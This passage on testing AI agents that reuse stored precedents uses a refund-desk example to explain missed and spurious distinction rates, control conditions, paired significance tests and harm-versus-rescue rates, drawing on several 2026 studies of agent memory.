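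The missed-distinction rate $m$ is the share of variants with a material change on which the agent keeps the old outcome. The spurious-distinction rate $s$ is the share of variants without a material change on which it changes the outcome. With 100 variants, 50 of each kind, four invented agents might score as follows.

| Agent | Missed, of 50 | Spurious, of 50 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
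| Always follows the precedent | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| Always departs from it | 0 | 50 | 50% |
| Lenient about differences | 18 | 2 | 80% |
| Strict about differences | 2 | 18 | 80% |

The agent that always follows the precedent gets half the answers right without comparing the cases. The other two agents both score 80%, but when the precedent granted a refund, one gives refunds it shouldn't and the other denies refunds to customers who deserve them.

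Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of variants. If $q$ is the share with a material change,

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \big[\,q\,m + (1-q)\,s\,\big]$$

In a test where only 10% of the variants had a material change, the agent that always follows precedent would score 90%, while the strict agent, which catches 96% of material differences, would score 67%. A test built from ordinary requests, most of which resemble their precedents, could therefore give a higher score to an agent that never looks for distinctions.

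Fifty variants of each kind is a fairly small test. If the variants are independent and the agent misses none of the 50, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%.

### Controls

An agent that refunds dropped goods may be copying the precedent, or it may have misread the policy and would refund them even without the precedent. Running the same variants under other conditions helps to show which explanation is correct.

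| Control | What the agent sees | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | The policy and the request | Errors that don't come from precedents |
| Empty lookup | A search that returns no cases | The effect of the search step itself |
| Labels swapped | The same facts with reversed outcomes | How far the agent copies outcomes |
| Facts swapped | Different facts with the same labels, or with none | How far the old facts move the decision |
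| Another case's precedents | Past cases that belong to a different request | Whether any old case would have the same effect |
| Exact repeat | The same prompt again | Random variation |

**No memory** is the most important of these, but how to interpret its results depends on the task. *The Memory Trust Gap* separates requests that an agent can't fulfil without a stored fact, such as "book my usual airline", from requests where a tool always supplies the current value. Only the tool-based requests can show memory making an agent worse, because an agent without memory is already guessing on the others. A return desk gets both kinds of request, since the policy answers some and leaves the rest to discretion.

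The **empty lookup** matters because adding a search changes the prompt even if the search finds nothing. Yao and colleagues found no detectable difference from this change. DeepSeek approved 53.6% of requests after an empty lookup and 55.6% with no lookup. Another agent might treat "no similar cases found" as a reason to refuse.

The team needs to swap labels and facts separately because they can have opposite effects on a decision, as they did in that study. Swapping a label doesn't change the right answer to the request as long as precedents are only advisory.

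**Precedents from another case** show whether the content of the old case matters. In *The Compliance Trap* (2026), memories that conflicted with the task lowered success by 9.5 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 26.0 for Gemini-3-Flash, while memories from a different task had almost no effect on average. But an average near zero can hide changes in both directions. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), Yang, Yan and colleagues gave a model stored web pages to help it answer factual questions. A page paired with a random question spoiled 14.5% of the answers that were right without it and fixed 11.8% of those that were wrong.

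**Exact repeats** show how much results vary when the request stays the same. Yang and colleagues sent 1,124 requests without memory, then sent the same requests a day later, and 82 of the results changed. A team that ran its test only once with memory and once without could mistake such changes for an effect of the case base.

### Comparing the same requests with and without memory

Suppose the agent decides 200 requests with and without its case base. These numbers are invented.

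| | Right with memory | Wrong with memory |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without memory** | 130 | 20 |
| **Wrong without memory** | 8 | 42 |

Adding memory loses 20 requests and gains 8. The 172 whose result didn't change can't show which way memory pushes, so the exact McNemar test ignores them. If memory were equally likely to help or hurt, each of the 28 changes would be like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8, in either direction, is

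$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{8}\binom{28}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{28} \approx 0.036$$

That is fairly good evidence of net harm. If the team compared 75% with 69% as though they came from two unrelated sets of requests, it would get a p-value of about 0.18 and might conclude that there was no effect. The paired test gives a p-value of about 0.0006 for gpt-5.4-mini's 38 losses and 13 gains with outdated records in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*.

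The harm rate is calculated only over answers that were right without memory, and the rescue rate only over those that were wrong. Here the harm rate is 20 out of 150, or 13%, and the rescue rate is 8 out of 50, or 16%. The agent is still worse off overall because many more of its answers were right without memory than wrong. Harm is hard to detect when the denominator is small. For pages that contained the answer, Yang and colleagues had only 16 pairs in which the model was right without the page, and they estimated that they could have detected a harm rate only if it was 44% or more.

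The coin-toss calculation assumes that the requests are independent, but ten variants of one precedent aren't, because an agent that misreads the precedent may get all ten wrong. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, accounts for this by resampling whole groups. At the return desk, the team would repeatedly draw precedents at random, keep all the variants of each one together, and measure how much the result varies.

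Asking the agent for each decision several times and averaging the answers also lets a test detect smaller differences. In a 164-question example in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging reduces the smallest difference a paired comparison can reliably detect from about 8 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

### Why average scores mislead

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, a review from October 2026, argues that researchers should report how often memory makes a result worse, as well as average accuracy. *MemDev-Bench* does so for coding agents. On one group of tasks, five memory systems with relevant history raised average success from 35.3% to 39.9%. That net gain includes new failures on 7.1% of the tasks, offset by new successes on 11.7%.

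An average can also hide a change over time. The review compares an agent that keeps what it has learned with the same agent after researchers reset its memory. With one memory system, Mem0, the agent that kept its memory was 7.1 points ahead after 64 training dialogues but 13.9 points behind after 256. A shop that tested its agent only after the first 64 dialogues would have missed the decline, so it makes sense to repeat the test as the case base grows.

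The review also separates four conditions for a memory to help: the system must keep the record, find it, use it, and get a better result. Improving an early step doesn't guarantee a better result. For instance, an agent with better search could find more precedents and still misapply them.

### Finding a record, using it and being harmed by it

In *COUNTERMEM*, Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026) measure several of these steps separately. Their agent stores corrections. When an action fails on a training task, a program tries small edits to it from the same starting point and keeps an edit if a checker, such as a test suite, gives it a better score. Each record includes a condition for using the correction. For example, a correction that changes > to ≥ in a database query applies when the task asks for people aged "at least 18", but not when it asks for people "strictly above" 18. On a later task,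 the agent drafts an action, and a trained selector then offers the agent one record or none.

*Coverage* is the share of searches that return at least one eligible record. *Harmful use* is the share of selected records that made the result worse, so a record the selector skips can't count as harmful. A selected record counts as neutral if the agent's action stays the same as its draft.

Pu and colleagues tested four kinds of transfer, with 60 pairs of tasks for each. Their agent solved 67.4% of new tasks in the same setting, such as the same database, and 52.6% in a different one. In the third kind, the same mistake appeared in a different form. The fourth is closest to a missed distinction and used look-alike tasks, which resemble the old task but make the old correction wrong. They compared their agent with ReasoningBank, a system that stores general strategies.

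| Look-alike tasks | ReasoningBank | COUNTERMEM |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that returned a record | 88.2% | 91.5% |
| Selected records that did harm | 27.6% | 11.8% |
| Tasks solved | 36.4% | 49.8% |

The two systems had nearly the same coverage, so a test of retrieval alone would have shown little difference between them. When Pu and colleagues removed the stored conditions from COUNTERMEM, harmful use rose to 34.2% on look-alike tasks, but on ordinary tasks it rose only from 4.2% to 6.1%. A test of only ordinary requests could easily have missed the value of the conditions.

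The comparison with ReasoningBank somewhat favors COUNTERMEM. A model wrote each look-alike task to make a condition already in a record false, and ReasoningBank has no such conditions. Comparing one system with and without its conditions gives better evidence because the rest of the system stays the same.

Pu and colleagues also gave the agent records that belonged to other decisions. For every 100 records retrieved, the mismatched records changed 21 actions, 17 of them for the worse. Properly matched records changed 29, 3 of them for the worse, so an agent that changes its answer less often is not necessarily safer.

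In separate paired runs on 600 tasks, COUNTERMEM rescued 94 more tasks than it broke, compared with 13 more for ReasoningBank. In formal verification, where a program checks mathematical proofs about code, COUNTERMEM rescued 17 tasks and broke 11. The paired test gives a p-value of about 0.34, so this gain could easily be due to chance.

Most agents have no selector, which makes it harder to observe whether they use a precedent. One option is to save the answer the agent gives before it sees any precedents and compare it with the final one. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, instead had a language model read the complete records of 8,000 coding runs and judge whether each memory had influenced the agent. The success rate was within 0.4 points of the rate without memory, but the judge found 714 memories that the agent acted on: 421 helped, 16 did harm, 64 made no difference, and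 the effect of the other 213 was unclear. Of the 16 runs with harmful use, 5 still succeeded, so counting failed tasks would have missed them. These figures depend on the judge's reading, and some of the unclear cases may also have been harmful.

### Errors the tests can miss

The variants cover only differences that someone thought of. If nobody on the team considers who installed a machine, no variant will mention installation, and the agent can score perfectly while ignoring it. COUNTERMEM's look-alike tasks have the same limit, since each one negates a condition that a record already states. The team can partly fix this by sampling real requests in which the agent followed a precedent and giving them to a staff member who hasn't seen the variants. Any difference that person would have asked about can become a new variant. Decisions that managers later reversed are another good source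 of variants.

An agent can also reach the correct outcome for the wrong reason. It might refuse a refund on dropped goods because they came back late, although the precedent shows that lateness alone isn't enough. Its explanation may not reveal this. Yao and colleagues searched 2,340 explanations for facts or phrases that appeared only in the precedents and found them in 48, even though changing the precedents' labels had a large effect on approval. The search could detect only copied wording, so it would have missed a vague reference to similar past cases. A better check is to remove any mention of the drop from the request and see whether the agent still refuses.

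Competent people will disagree about some variants, and a final consensus can hide how many. The team should keep each person's first answer and report the disputed variants separately, along with how often the agent passes them to a person. Disputed variants can still reveal spurious distinctions, because finding one doesn't always require knowing the right outcome. Staff may not agree whether request A deserves a refund, but they can agree that the answer shouldn't depend on whether the worn goods are a lamp or a toaster.
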